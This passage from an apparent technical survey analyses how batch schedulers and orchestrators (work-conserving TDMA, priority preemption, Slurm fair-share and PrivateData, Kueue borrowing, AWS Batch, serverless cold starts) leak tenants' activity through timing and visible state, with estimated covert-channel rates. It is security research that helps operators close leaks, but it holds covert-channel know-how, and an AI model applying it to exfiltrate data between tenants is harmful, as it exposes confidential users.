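One compromise is to keep the timetable but give away slots that their owner doesn't need, which Gong and Kiyavash call work-conserving TDMA. Suppose the odd slots belong to the user and the even slots to the attacker. The attacker can find out when the user is busy by submitting a job in every odd slot, because the job runs at once if the user has nothing to run and otherwise waits for the next even slot.

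The attacker can't see what happens in the even slots because it leaves them free, so a job the user submits then runs immediately and delays nothing the attacker can measure. For a user whose load is close to zero, the attacker therefore learns exactly half of the arrival pattern. At a load of 10 percent, the attacker learns at least 53 percent. This is much better for the user than round robin, which leaks 95 percent or more, but much worse than strict TDMA, which leaks nothing.

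A cooperating sender avoids the slots the receiver can't see. It can send one bit every two slots by either submitting a job or not in each odd slot, which gives 30 bits an hour with one-minute jobs. Giving away unused slots therefore halves the leak from a quiet user, but a cooperating sender and receiver still keep more than 70 percent of their round-robin rate.

### What every work-conserving scheduler leaks

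Gong and Kiyavash also prove a lower bound for every deterministic work-conserving scheduler, meaning one where the same arrivals always lead to the same order of service. The proof depends on which job the scheduler runs first when the attacker and the user both submit one to an empty queue in the same slot. The attacker's delay reveals the user's job if that job runs first, but the attacker learns nothing if their own job does.

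A scheduler that knew which user was malicious could always serve that one first. Without that knowledge, any fixed way of settling ties will sometimes favour the wrong user, and in the worst case the victim goes first at least half the time. The leak in bits per slot is therefore at least

½ × ω × P(empty) × H(λ),

where ω is the fraction of slots in which the attacker probes, P(empty) is the chance that a probe finds the queue empty, and H(λ) is the entropy per slot of the user's arrivals at load λ.

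As the user's load approaches zero, the attacker can probe in almost every slot and nearly always finds the queue empty. The lower bound on the leak then approaches half the user's pattern, which is exactly what work-conserving TDMA leaks. No deterministic work-conserving scheduler therefore does better for very light users. The bound is weaker at higher loads. If the user submits in one slot out of ten and the attacker probes every second slot, it guarantees a leak of only about 25 percent. Gong and Kiyavash stress light loads because they are common, citing a 2008 estimate that data-centre servers ran at 5 to 20 percent of capacity on average. That estimate does not describe a batch cluster with a permanent queue.

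Gong and Kiyavash find that, for light users, round robin leaks nearly everything and work-conserving TDMA only half. This seems to contradict *Delay-Privacy Tradeoff in the Design of Scheduling Policies* (Kadloor and Kiyavash, 2015), which proves that round robin gives the best privacy of all work-conserving schedulers, including randomised ones.

Both theorems are correct, but they assume different attackers. Kadloor and Kiyavash allow arbitrarily small probes, so their attacker can constantly check whether the machine is busy. No work-conserving scheduler can hide this, because a probe that arrives at an idle machine must start at once. Round robin reveals little else, since a tiny probe waits behind at most one of the user's jobs, whereas under FCFS it waits behind all of them.

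With Gong and Kiyavash's full-sized probes, the attacker can no longer check the machine continuously. The leak then depends on which slots the attacker can observe, and a timetable that hides every other slot leaks less than one that lets the attacker compete for all of them. The papers also measure privacy differently, one by job counts and the other by exact arrival slots.

An operator choosing between these rules therefore needs to know the smallest job the system will accept. If it accepts jobs that are tiny compared with ordinary ones, no work-conserving policy protects privacy better than round robin by Kadloor and Kiyavash's measure. Even then, round robin offers little privacy, and the conference version of their paper was titled *Delay optimal policies offer very little privacy* (2013). A cooperating sender and receiver using tiny probes could also approach one bit per slot under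 round robin, as under FCFS, because the receiver could tell from each probe whether one of the sender's jobs was running.

### Priority and preemption

When an urgent tenant and an ordinary tenant share a machine under priority scheduling with preemption, information can leak from the urgent tenant to the ordinary one, but not the other way round. Preemption means that the scheduler interrupts an ordinary job as soon as an urgent one arrives and resumes it later. The ordinary tenant's jobs therefore take longer whenever urgent work arrives, and the urgent tenant can use these delays to send signals. Apart from a small switching delay, the urgent tenant's jobs take as long as they would on a private machine, so the urgent tenant can't learn anything about the ordinary tenant from their timing.

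Without preemption, some information also leaks from low-priority tenants to high-priority ones. An urgent job that arrives while an ordinary job is running has to wait for it to finish. If ordinary jobs last an hour, that wait can be most of an hour, which is easy to measure. If the scheduler recomputes priorities from past use, the direction of the leak can also change over time, because two tenants can swap priorities.

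By this logic, an operator who wants to stop a leak from a confidential tenant to an untrusted one should give the untrusted tenant higher priority. Many organisations would do the opposite, because their most sensitive work is often their most urgent.

*Covert Timing Channel Analysis of Rate Monotonic Real-Time Scheduling Algorithm* (Son and Alves-Foss, 2006) studies this problem in systems where tasks repeat at fixed intervals and must finish before a deadline. Rate-monotonic scheduling gives the highest priority to the task that repeats most often and lets it preempt the others. In the paper's model, a secret task is the sender, a public task is the receiver, and a third task creates noise. The public task repeats least often, so it has the lowest priority. The processor time its job needs is known, and the task measures how long the job takes to finish.

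In one example, the receiver's job needs one unit of processor time, and two other tasks, one of them secret, each run for one or two units before it. The job finishes after three, four or five units. Three means the secret task ran for one unit, and five means it ran for two. Four is ambiguous because either task could have caused the extra delay. If each task runs for one or two units at random, half of the readings are unambiguous, so the receiver learns half a bit per reading on average.

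The general proof uses the same two extremes. The receiver's response time is the longest possible only if every higher-priority task ran for its maximum time on each occasion, and the shortest possible only if each ran for its minimum. In either case, the receiver can infer exactly what the secret task did. Son and Alves-Foss conclude that noise from a third task can never fully close the channel in this configuration. They did not calculate a rate, and if the third task rarely reaches its extremes, the receiver may wait a long time for an unambiguous response time.

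The channel disappears if the public task repeats most often, because it then has the highest priority. Son and Alves-Foss point out that this may be impossible when the secret task needs more of the processor. Common defences such as random delays and inaccurate clocks are also hard to use, because real-time tasks have deadlines and need accurate time.

Their proof applies to the standard rate-monotonic rule, but a modified scheduler can avoid the leak. Völp, Hamann and Härtig (2008) modified a fixed-priority scheduler and verified with a proof-checking program that it prevents this kind of interference. Krüger, Völp and Fohler explain that when a high-priority task stops early, the system runs an idle task in its place, so that the early stop doesn't affect lower-priority tasks. Like strict TDMA, the modified scheduler closes the channel by leaving the processor idle while other work is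 waiting.

### The rules compared

The table lists the main results for two users. The percentages give the share of an unwitting user's arrival pattern that an attacker learns, and the covert rates are in bits per slot.

| Rule | Leak from an unwitting user | Covert rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 96% at 10% load, 75% at 50% load | 0.8114 | All jobs and probes take one slot |
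| Round robin | At least 95% at 10% load | 0.6942 | All jobs and probes take one slot |
| Longest queue first | 100% at any load | Approaches 1 | All jobs and probes take one slot |
| TDMA that gives away unused slots | 50% as load approaches zero, at least 53% at 10% load | At least 0.5 | All jobs and probes take one slot; tenants have equal numbers of slots |
| Strict TDMA | None | 0 | Timetable never depends on demand |
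| Any deterministic work-conserving rule | At least 50% as load approaches zero | Depends on the rule | Scheduler doesn't know which user to protect |
| Fixed priority with preemption | Only from higher to lower priority | 0 if the receiver has the higher priority, otherwise above 0 | Switching between jobs costs no time |

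## How fair-share accounting strengthens or weakens the signal

Fair share lowers the priority of tenants who have used more than their allotted part of the system, so the scheduler has to keep a record of past use. Under the rules compared so far, a tenant's jobs stop affecting other tenants soon after they finish, but under fair share a job that ended last week can still change who goes first today. The receiver can therefore submit its probe days after the sender's jobs finish.

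The analysis below relies on the schedulers' published rules, and no measurement of leakage through fair-share priorities supports it. The rules show what can influence a job's wait, but not how many bits per hour would get through on a working cluster.

### How Slurm scores past use

Slurm, a scheduler that many university clusters run, gives each waiting job a priority number and generally starts the job with the highest number first. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, the number is a weighted sum of factors, each between 0 and 1, including the job's size, how long it has waited and its owner's fair share. Administrators choose the weights.

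The fair-share factor depends on processor time, and old use counts for less than new use. By default, the weight of past use halves every seven days, and Slurm recalculates it every five minutes. If u₀ is a tenant's use in the current period, u₁ its use in the period before, and so on, the tenant's recorded use is

H = u₀ + D·u₁ + D²·u₂ + …

The decay factor D is slightly below 1, about 0.99966 with the default settings. Slurm adds up everyone's use in the same way, and a tenant's H divided by that total is U, its fraction of recent use. S is the fraction of the machine that administrators have allotted to the tenant. An older edition of Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives the classic fair-share factor as

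F = 2^(−U/S).

A tenant's fair-share factor is 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 if it has used exactly its share, and 0.25 if it has used twice its share. Slurm's *Depth-Oblivious Fair-share Factor*, in the version 25.11 documentation, gives the same formula for accounts at the top level. The University of Surrey's *Job priority and "Fairshare"* describes a cluster that uses it with a half-life of 30 days. Since version 19.05, however, Slurm's default has been Fair Tree, an algorithm that turns past use into a ranking.

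### How one tenant's jobs change another's score

Suppose the receiver's share is a quarter of the machine, so S = 0.25, and it has used 100 of the 400 core-hours on record, so U = 0.25 and F = 0.5. (A core-hour is one processor core for one hour.) Another tenant then uses 400 more core-hours, quickly enough that decay hardly matters. The total rises to 800 while the receiver's own usage stays at 100, so its U falls to 0.125 and its F rises to 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71.

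A receiver who can see F can also calculate how much other tenants have used. A factor of 0.71 means U is 0.125, so the total must be 100/0.125 = 800 core-hours, and other tenants must have used 400 core-hours since the last reading. This is a storage channel. Hiding the factor closes it but leaves a timing channel through the order in which jobs start.

The effect on that order can be large. In SchedMD's sample configuration, fair share has a weight of 10,000, while time spent waiting has a weight of 1,000 and reaches its maximum after two weeks. The receiver's gain is worth about 2,070 points, roughly twice the most a job can get by waiting. If the other tenant began with the same share and record, its U is now 500/800 and its F has dropped to 0.18, which puts it 5,300 points behind the receiver. The sample's other weights total 3,000, so the receiver's jobs will go ahead of the other tenant's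 whatever their size or age.

Under fair-share accounting, the sender's jobs delay the receiver while they are running, but afterwards they move the receiver forward in the queue. This later effect is the opposite of the one under FCFS.

Tenants who took no part also gain priority. The burst halves U for each of them, so fair share alone leaves their order relative to the receiver unchanged. But the gaps between their fair-share scores and the receiver's do change, which can alter the order once Slurm adds the points for job age and size.

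The receiver's own past use determines how strongly F responds. A receiver that has never used the machine has F = 1 whatever anyone else does. F responds most when the receiver has used about 1.4 times its share. For a receiver that has used exactly its share, a 1 percent rise in everyone's total use adds about 34 points in the sample configuration, as many as a job gains by waiting nearly twelve hours.

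### Why decay doesn't erase the trace

Decay halves everyone's old use equally, so the signal has no fixed lifetime and would last indefinitely on an idle cluster. If nobody runs anything for a week after the burst, the receiver's record falls from 100 core-hours to 50 and the total falls from 800 to 400, so U is still 0.125 and F is still 0.71.

New use dilutes the trace. Suppose the cluster runs 400 core-hours of jobs each week, the receiver submits its usual quarter, and each week's new use counts in full when the week ends. After one week, the receiver has 150 of 800 core-hours on record and F has fallen to 0.59. F falls to 0.55 after the second week and 0.52 after the third, so the trace roughly halves every week. If the cluster ran three times as much work in the first week, F would fall to 0.55 by the end of that week.

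A tenant's raw usage record shrinks quickly, but the trace it leaves may fade much more slowly. ASU Research Computing's *Slurm Fairshare Score* calculates that with a one-week half-life, 20,000 core-hours count for about one core-second after 26 weeks. In SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025), a support engineer calculates that a one-day half-life removes 96.9 percent of an idle user's recorded use in five days. The tenant's fraction of total recorded use falls that far only if other tenants run enough jobs to keep the total from shrinking too.

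Even if fair-share accounting has a long memory, a receiver that checks once a week gets only one number that combines everyone's use, so it can't tell a steady load from a busy night. To send several bits, the sender has to change the total between readings, and the receiver has to subtract what was already there.

### A ranking that flips

Cox and Morrison, in *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, describe Slurm's current default. Administrators arrange accounts in a tree, with users and smaller accounts inside larger ones. Slurm gives each account or user the value

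LF = S/U,

where S and U are now fractions of the total for its siblings, meaning the accounts and users directly under the same parent. It sorts the siblings by LF and places every user in a higher account above every user in a lower one. A user's factor is the resulting rank divided by the number of users, and the top user gets 1.0.

In the worked example, the receiver's LF rises from 1 to 2. If the receiver's account was already ahead of the sender's, the receiver's factor doesn't change, because the ranking depends only on the order of the accounts, not the size of the gap. Near a tie, small changes have large effects. If two accounts have 50 users each, users in the leading account have factors from 0.51 to 1.00 and the rest have 0.01 to 0.50. When the accounts swap places, every user's factor moves by 0.5, which is 5,000 points at the sample weight, even if a single core-hour caused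 the swap. In *Understanding fairshare factor*, Roche (2022) explained this to an administrator who had plotted several accounts' factors and was puzzled by the changes. Roche wrote that with only two accounts competing, the result always looks extreme as it flips between them.

The order of two sibling accounts depends only on their own shares and use, because the total and the decay cancel out of the comparison. A sender can therefore push its account below the receiver's by running jobs, but can't bring it back up by waiting. The receiver's account has to use more of the machine first, so repeated signals use processor time on both sides.

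Slurm runs the Fair Tree calculation every five minutes by default, so the order of two accounts can change at most twelve times an hour. A receiver who learns only which account is ahead therefore gets at most 12 bits an hour, compared with 30 in the one-machine example. At that rate, sending a 512-bit key would take about 43 hours. The real rate would be lower, because the receiver has to wait for jobs to start before it can see their order.

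### Tenants who share an account

Users in the same account affect each other more directly, because the classic Slurm formula counts the account's use as well as the user's own. A colleague's jobs lower a user's score, while an outsider's jobs raise it. The older Slurm documentation gives an example in which two users have equal shares of one account. One has used a quarter of the machine and the other has run nothing. The idle user's factor is 0.125, but it would be 1 if only that user's own use counted.

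OpenPBS, another batch scheduler, borrowed this calculation from Slurm. In its example, Suzy has run nothing and has a larger target share than Bob, but she scores 0.367 and he scores 0.866 because someone in her group has used so much. Under Fair Tree, heavy use by one member can similarly drop the whole account below its sibling accounts.

Putting two tenants in separate top-level accounts removes this link, but they can still affect each other through the total in the classic formula and through the order of their accounts in Fair Tree. One setting in the classic scheme strengthens the link by giving all users in an account the same factor, based on the account's total use, so each user's jobs change a colleague's factor exactly as much as their own.

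### How a small change becomes a long wait

Backfill can turn a one-point difference in priority into a day's delay. Without it, Slurm starts the jobs in each partition (a group of machines with its own queue) strictly in priority order, and machines sit idle while a large job waits for enough of them to become free. Backfill, which is on by default, lets a lower-priority job start early if that won't delay the expected start of any higher-priority job, as Slurm's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* explains.

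Suppose one machine is free for the next two hours, after which a job that needs the entire cluster will run for a day. Two tenants each have a two-hour job waiting. The job with the higher priority starts at once, and the other waits 26 hours. If their priorities are nearly equal, a small amount of past use decides which one starts first.

Backfill can also hide the fair-share signal. If a gap in the schedule has room for two jobs, both start immediately, whatever their priorities. Small probe jobs fit into many gaps, so on a lightly loaded cluster a receiver may learn nothing about its fair share from its waits.

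Limits on the scheduler's work add more thresholds. By default, Slurm looks for backfill opportunities every 30 seconds and considers 100 jobs each time, starting with the highest priority. A job that slips from 100th to 101st place isn't considered in that round. MSU ICER's *How Jobs are Scheduled* describes a Michigan State University cluster where lower-priority jobs can delay a job whose priority is below 3,000. A small change in fair share can therefore remove a job's protection from such delays.

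Fair share causes long waits in practice. In SchedMD's *backfill for HPC cluster* (2019), a support engineer examined a cluster's queue and found several multi-machine jobs held up by low priority, mostly because of the fair-share factor. The exchange was about scheduling, and nobody tried to infer other users' activity from the delays.

The weights determine how finely job order reflects past use. Slurm's priorities are whole numbers, so with a fair-share weight of 10, factors of 0.59534 and 0.50002 produce the same priority. SchedMD recommends weights of around 1,000 or more for important factors to avoid such ties. An example configuration in DTU Physics' *Slurm job scheduler* sets the fair-share weight to 1,000,000 and the waiting-time weight to 100,000. The ratio is the same as in SchedMD's sample, but with these larger weights, differences in past use that are a hundred times smaller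 can change a job's priority.

Fair share also exposes light users to an attacker who probes constantly. The probes build up a large usage record, so the scheduler puts them behind the jobs of any tenant who has used less. In the slotted model, suppose the attacker and the user have equal shares and past use alone decides the order. A user who fills less than half the machine then always goes first. The attacker's waiting probe loses a slot exactly when the user submits a job, so the attacker learns the user's complete arrival pattern, as under longest queue first.

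### What weakens the signal

A larger and busier cluster weakens the signal because each tenant's use is a smaller part of the total. In the worked example, with 400 core-hours on record and a weight of 10,000, another tenant's use of about seven core-minutes moves the receiver's classic priority by one point. With a million core-hours on record, the same change takes about 290 core-hours. Other active tenants also add noise, because the receiver can't tell whose use changed the total.

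A lower fair-share weight has a similar effect. Cox and Morrison suggest that under Fair Tree the weight can be as low as one or two times the number of users. With 100 users, the swap that was worth 5,000 points would then be worth 50 to 100. A job could make up that difference by waiting a day or two under the sample's age rule.

Slower updates give a receiver fewer readings. If Slurm recalculated past use every hour instead of every five minutes, the receiver would get one new value an hour instead of twelve, but a change in use would still appear in full at the next update. Administrators can also turn decay off and reset all records at a fixed interval, such as monthly. The reset erases the trace of earlier use, but until then that use keeps its full weight.

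Caps on jobs per tenant limit how quickly a sender can change the load. Slurm, for instance, can limit how many of a user's jobs start in each round of backfill, but doesn't by default. A cap on the number of jobs is less effective if the sender can submit larger ones.

If the scheduler divided a tenant's use by a fixed number instead of by everyone's total use, a displayed score would not reveal that total. The score would depend only on the tenant's own record, and decay would then erase old use. The tenant's place in the queue would still depend on how its score compared with everyone else's.

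### Quotas and borrowing

A hard quota removes most of this dependence. Each tenant can use a fixed amount of capacity, and a job starts if the tenant's own running jobs leave room for it. Other tenants' load doesn't affect when the job starts, as long as the cluster has enough hardware to meet all the quotas at once. Idle capacity goes to waste, as it does under strict time-division scheduling.

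Kueue, an add-on that decides when jobs on a Kubernetes cluster may start, lets administrators relax this rule. Each team has a queue with its own quota, and queues in the same group, or cohort, can borrow each other's unused quota. In an example from Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas*, team A has a quota of 9 processors and can borrow up to 6 more.

Suppose team B also has 9 processors and team A, with nothing running, submits a job that needs 12. Under the admission test in Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, the job must fit within the unused quota of the whole cohort and within team A's own limit of 15. The job therefore starts only if team B is using 6 processors or fewer, so team A can tell whether team B is using more than 6 by seeing whether the job waits. With hard quotas, a 12-processor job would never start, and a job of up to 9 would start regardless of team B's usage.

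Borrowing restores the dependence because one team can borrow exactly what others leave unused. Kueue's *Preemption* defines borrowable resources this way. Queues normally borrow in first-come, first-served order, so borrowers can also delay one another. With the fair-sharing option, a waiting queue can evict other queues' jobs until it has an equal or weighted share of the borrowable resources.

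The owner of borrowed capacity can also take it back by evicting the borrower's job. The borrower immediately learns from the eviction that the owner has new work, and Kueue records the identifier of the job that caused the eviction. As with priority and preemption, information leaks mainly one way, here from the owner to the borrower. If administrators turn off this kind of eviction, the owner can also learn about the borrower's activity from delays to its own jobs.

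Administrators can limit how much each queue lends and borrows, as another edition of Kueue's *Cluster Queue* describes. A confidential team that does neither would have a hard quota again, while other teams could keep sharing. However, that team must not be able to use extra quota that belongs to the cohort as a whole, because Kueue treats that quota as a shared pool.

Kueue can also account for past use when admitting jobs. This option, called admission fair sharing, first admits jobs from tenants who have used less over time and never evicts running jobs (Red Hat, 2026). The example settings in Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* use a half-life of 168 hours and an update every five minutes, the same as Slurm's defaults. Setting the half-life to zero makes Kueue discard past use immediately. This removes the trace of earlier activity, but borrowing still reveals current activity.

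AWS Batch, Amazon's managed service for batch jobs, offers the same choice in a simpler form. AWS (2026) announced quota shares in March for jobs that train machine-learning models on its SageMaker service. Administrators can divide a queue into up to 20 shares, each with its own capacity, and AWS's *Quota shares* lists three settings for idle capacity. The last two columns follow from those rules and cover only how quotas affect when jobs start.

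| Setting | What happens to idle capacity | Does the tenant's activity affect others? | Do others affect the tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | It stays idle | No | No |
| Lend | Other shares can borrow it | Yes, borrowers gain or lose capacity | Only while the service evicts borrowers |
| Lend and borrow | Other shares can borrow it, and the tenant can borrow theirs | Yes | Yes |

AWS's *Creating quota shares* gives an example in which a tenant can borrow an amount equal to its own capacity. That tenant might have double its own capacity one minute and only its own capacity the next, depending on what the lenders submit.

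AWS Batch also has its own fair-share policy, which can amplify the signal in an unusual way. The service can reserve part of a queue's capacity for newcomers, and the reserved fraction shrinks as more tenants become active. AWS's *FairsharePolicy* gives an example in which the service holds back 50 percent with one active tenant, 25 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three. A tenant counts as active if it has any job waiting or running, according to AWS's *Use fair-share scheduling to help schedule jobs*. On a queue with 1,000 processors, a third tenant's first small job would therefore release 125 processors from the reserve. If the first two tenants had jobs waiting for that capacity, they could detect the newcomer's arrival from their own start times, even though its job used almost no capacity.

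## Queue depth and dispatch latency in working batch systems and orchestrators

The capacity results assume a receiver who must infer the state of the queue from its own delays, but on many working clusters the receiver can look it up. If a status command lists every waiting job, the receiver learns more from running it once than from hours of probing.

### What Slurm shows by default

*Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) describes Slurm as the de facto standard scheduler on supercomputers and Kubernetes as the standard for cloud and container systems. Slurm makes all information visible to all users by default, according to SchedMD's configuration reference. An ordinary user can list everyone's waiting and running jobs, count the backlog and see which machines are free. Slurm also shows why each job is waiting, such as a lack of free resources or the presence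 of higher-priority jobs, and often gives an expected start time. It doesn't print a queue position, but a user can work one out by sorting the waiting jobs by priority.

A readable queue is a storage channel that needs no probes and only a clock accurate to about a minute. Other tenants add no noise, because the list shows who owns each job. If the sender keeps between 0 and 15 jobs waiting, each reading carries four bits, and one reading a minute gives 240 bits an hour. The timing channel through a first-come, first-served queue of one-minute jobs has a capacity of only 49 bits an hour, even without noise.

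Text fields can hold far more. Burian (2021), in *Limit job detail in scontrol without limiting squeue*, warned other administrators that Slurm's `scontrol` command shows any user the pathnames of other people's job scripts and output files. Users who put confidential information in a pathname, thinking that directory permissions protect it, therefore reveal it to everyone on the cluster. A pathname can also hold an entire encryption key, so a sender and receiver on such a cluster would have no reason to use a timing channel.

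### What PrivateData hides

Administrators can restrict this information with the PrivateData setting, which lists what to hide from ordinary users. The first two columns below summarise SchedMD's description of the main options, and the third follows from how the scheduler works.

| Option | What it hides | What a tenant can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Other users' jobs | The load, from the tenant's own waits, pending reasons and expected start times |
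| Usage | Other users' recorded use | Changes in total use, if the tenant can see its own classic fair-share factor |
| Nodes and partitions | The state of machines and partitions | Whether there is room, from whether a small job starts at once |
| Reservations | Reservations the user can't use | That something is holding capacity back, if jobs wait while machines are idle |

HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* recommends hiding accounts, users, usage, jobs and events as a starting point. That list leaves out nodes and partitions, so a tenant could still count the idle machines. The count reflects everyone's activity, so it is a noisier signal than a list of jobs with names attached, but it takes no effort to read.

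The setting is easy to apply incompletely. Slurm keeps current jobs in its main control program and past jobs in a separate accounting database, each with its own configuration file. In a mailing-list thread, *Is there bug in PrivateData=jobs option of slurmdbd?* (2021), an administrator had changed only the control program's file and found that ordinary users could still read everyone's job records from the database. kmorimoto (2025), in *PrivateData*, reported a similar gap to SchedMD. With four options set in the database's file, a test user could list only their own past jobs, but a reporting command still showed every user's consumption.

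Hiding jobs also causes problems for honest users. Burian wanted to conceal the details of other people's jobs while leaving the queue visible, but found that PrivateData hides even the fact that others have jobs waiting. Users then can't tell whether their job is broken or the cluster is busy.

Even with every PrivateData option set, tenants can still see the status of their own jobs, which depends on other tenants' jobs. If a job's pending reason changes from a lack of resources to a lack of priority, another user has probably submitted a higher-priority job. The expected start time may also change when others submit work. A tenant can read both values repeatedly while a single job waits, so this storage channel works even if that job never runs.

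### Kubernetes, Kueue and Airflow

Under Kubernetes's usual access-control scheme, by contrast, users can do nothing until an administrator grants them permission, typically within one namespace, a section of the cluster that belongs to one team. A tenant with access only to its own namespace can't list other teams' jobs. But when the scheduler can't place one of the tenant's jobs, it attaches a message giving the number of unsuitable machines, which changes with other tenants' jobs, and the reasons, such as too little free processor capacity on eight of ten.

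Kueue, a Kubernetes add-on that manages quotas, can show a permitted user a waiting job's position both in the team's own queue and in the larger queue that several teams share. Subtracting the first position from the second gives the number of other teams' jobs ahead.

Apache Airflow, a workflow engine that runs tasks in a set order, is closer to Slurm in what it lets users see by default. Its standard read-only role shows every workflow in the installation, including when each task was queued and when it started, unless administrators restrict the role. Teams that share an installation and have this role can therefore read one another's timing directly.

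### Scheduling cycles and polling

When a system hides its queue, a tenant has to rely on delay, which includes dispatch latency. In Slurm, this latency depends partly on how often the scheduler runs. According to SchedMD, Slurm makes a quick scheduling attempt after any event that might let a job start, such as another job finishing. By default, this attempt covers 100 jobs. A slower loop tests all waiting jobs every 60 seconds, and Slurm can hold a new batch job for up to three seconds to handle many submissions together. A job far down the list may therefore wait up to a minute after a machine becomes free for it.

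Polling blurs small delays but doesn't remove them. Suppose a scheduler checks for free machines once a minute and a sender releases one five seconds later than usual. In eleven cases out of twelve, the machine is still free in time for the same check, and the receiver's job starts on schedule. In the twelfth, the machine misses that check and the job starts a full minute late. The average delay is still five seconds, so a receiver with enough probes can detect it.

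Some optional Slurm settings let one tenant delay another without competing for the same processors. Administrators can make Slurm pause scheduling briefly while a finished job cleans up, so that it can allocate the freed machines together. Unless they also set a second option, a job finishing in one partition then keeps the main scheduler from starting jobs in any partition. Another setting, off by default, postpones scheduling when the control program is handling too many requests, so a tenant can delay other people's jobs just by sending requests. On clusters that switch off idle machines to save power, Slurm wakes at most 300 machines a minute by default, and a large job could use up that allowance just before a small one needs it.

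### Retries

Many orchestrators use back-off, which means they retry a failed step after a pause that grows each time. Kubernetes, for example, lengthens the pause after each failed download of a container image (the packaged program that a job runs), up to five minutes. Back-off can magnify a small delay. If the pauses last one, two, four and eight seconds, the attempts come at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. A resource that becomes free at 6.9 seconds lets the job start at 7, but one that becomes free at 7.1 seconds leaves it waiting until 15. A sender who holds the resource for an extra fifth of a second can therefore delay the job's start by eight seconds, which is much easier to measure.

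The same rule makes the delay harder to interpret. A job starts at the same time whether the resource becomes free just after 7 seconds or just before 15, so the receiver learns only the interval in which it became free. Schedulers that add a random amount to each pause spread out the starts further.

### Image downloads and cold starts

After the scheduler chooses a machine, that machine has to fetch the program and prepare to run it. Serverless platforms, which run short functions on demand, are a good place to measure this step because it can take longer than the function itself. If a prepared copy of the function is in memory, the request gets a warm start. Otherwise, it gets a cold start, in which the platform creates a container and loads the code.

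Qiu, Jha and colleagues measured waiting time and running time separately on OpenWhisk, an open-source serverless platform, in *Is Function-as-a-Service a Good Fit for Latency-Critical Services?*. They shrank the containers so that one server held 12 instead of 2. At the 99th percentile, the delay that only one request in a hundred exceeds, waiting time fell from 1.8 seconds by a factor of almost 50, but running time rose by a factor of almost 16 because the containers competed for the processor. An operator who shortens a queue by packing more jobs onto each machine can therefore make a tenant's running time, instead of its waiting time, depend on other tenants' jobs. Platforms also evict idle containers to make room for active ones, so another tenant's burst of work can turn a tenant's next warm start into a cold one.

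Management software now adds little time to a cold start. Chai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this time in *Fork in the Road* on the serverless platform of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that handles about 100 million function calls a day. Messages between the software layers that create a container took 18 to 25 milliseconds, or 30 to 40 percent of a cold start under Catalyzer, a fast-start system the company already used.

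Chai and colleagues also showed that a container can take longer to initialise when others are starting on the same server. Initialisation took 5.2 to 9.9 milliseconds with one start at a time and 5.5 to 17.7 with 24 in parallel. A single reading of 7 milliseconds is therefore weak evidence about the server's load, but a reading of 15 suggests that other functions are starting. Copying a prepared process slowed far more, from 1.45 milliseconds alone to nearly 418 in the worst case under load, because the copies competed for locks inside the operating system.

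AFaaS, the replacement system built by Chai and colleagues, calls functions directly instead of loading a separate program each time, and sets aside some resources in advance. Under heavy load, its start times ranged from 7 to 15 milliseconds, compared with 38 to 74 for Catalyzer. AFaaS was designed for speed rather than secrecy, but it also left less timing variation for a receiver to read. Differences this small matter mainly to tenants who can start many functions a second.

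### A management loop in OpenStack

OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, has a slower control loop that tenants can observe. Each physical machine enforces virtual firewall rules about which traffic may reach a tenant's virtual machine, and a local agent updates those rules. *Monitoring the Update Time of Virtual Firewalls in the Cloud* (Baek, Eide and colleagues, 2018) gives the update period as two seconds and shows that a tenant can detect from inside its own virtual machine when a change takes effect. Baek's University of Utah dissertation, *Interparty visibility in a cloud computing platform* (2018), used the state of these firewalls as a side channel into management activity on the host machine.

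The loop can leak information because one agent serves all the tenants on the machine. Handling more requests in one pass lengthens the pass and delays the next update. A tenant who can time successive updates then learns how much management work the agent is doing, and a tenant who requests extra changes can lengthen a pass on purpose. The receiver gets at most one reading per pass. If it can tell only a long pass from a short one, the rate can't exceed half a bit per second, or 1,800 bits an hour, and noise would lower it.

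That ceiling is far above what a queue of ten-minute jobs could reach, and processor quotas wouldn't affect it, because the signal travels through the control plane. Some control-plane channels don't need timing. In *Whispers in the Cloud*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2016) found one in OpenStack that uses the result of a request to create a virtual machine.

### How variable real waits are

A receiver on a batch cluster has to pick out the sender's effect from waits that already vary, by Reuther and colleagues' account, from minutes to weeks. Whitton (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested six machine-learning methods for predicting wait and running times on records from Grizzly, a medium-sized supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The lowest root-mean-square error for waits, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was 3,105 minutes (about 52 hours) for the 2018 data and about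 1,261 minutes (21 hours) for 2022. The lowest errors for running time were only 272 and 228 minutes.

Schedulers predict waits badly because they plan around users' estimates of how long jobs will run, and these estimates are often wrong (Whitton, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Are We There Yet?*). The paper's machine-learning models improved on the scheduler's predictions by a factor of 4.1, using simulated data based on real job records. A tenant who watches the expected start time of its own job will therefore see it move whenever a job ends early, as well as when others submit work.

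In *A Hierarchical Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Job Queue Times*, Lovell, Wisniewski and colleagues studied 3.8 million jobs on Anvil, a Slurm cluster at Purdue University. The average job used 15 percent of the time it requested. Most jobs (87 percent) started within ten minutes, but a few waited for days. Their neural network correctly predicted whether a job would wait more than ten minutes about 90 percent of the time. For jobs that did wait longer, its predicted wait times were off by an average of 98 percent.

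These errors overstate the noise a receiver would face. A prediction tool has to handle every job users submit, including huge ones, but a receiver can keep submitting the same small probe. The receiver also only needs to distinguish a busy cluster from a quiet one, not forecast the wait in minutes.

Garénaux and Bodin (2026), in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, provide evidence that much of the variation in wait times comes from users' behaviour. They analysed a week of Slurm records from October 2025 and another from March 2026 on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. Users often submitted dozens or hundreds of identical jobs at nearly the same time. For more than 40 percent of all jobs, the wait rose almost linearly with the job's place in its burst, so two identical jobs from one user could have very different waits.

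Garénaux and Bodin rule out fair share as the main cause, because the effect disappeared between bursts, while Jean Zay halves the weight of past use only every 14 days. They suggest the cause is a mechanism meant to slow bulk submissions. A limit on each user's running jobs would produce this pattern, but so would a full partition running the burst's jobs one at a time.

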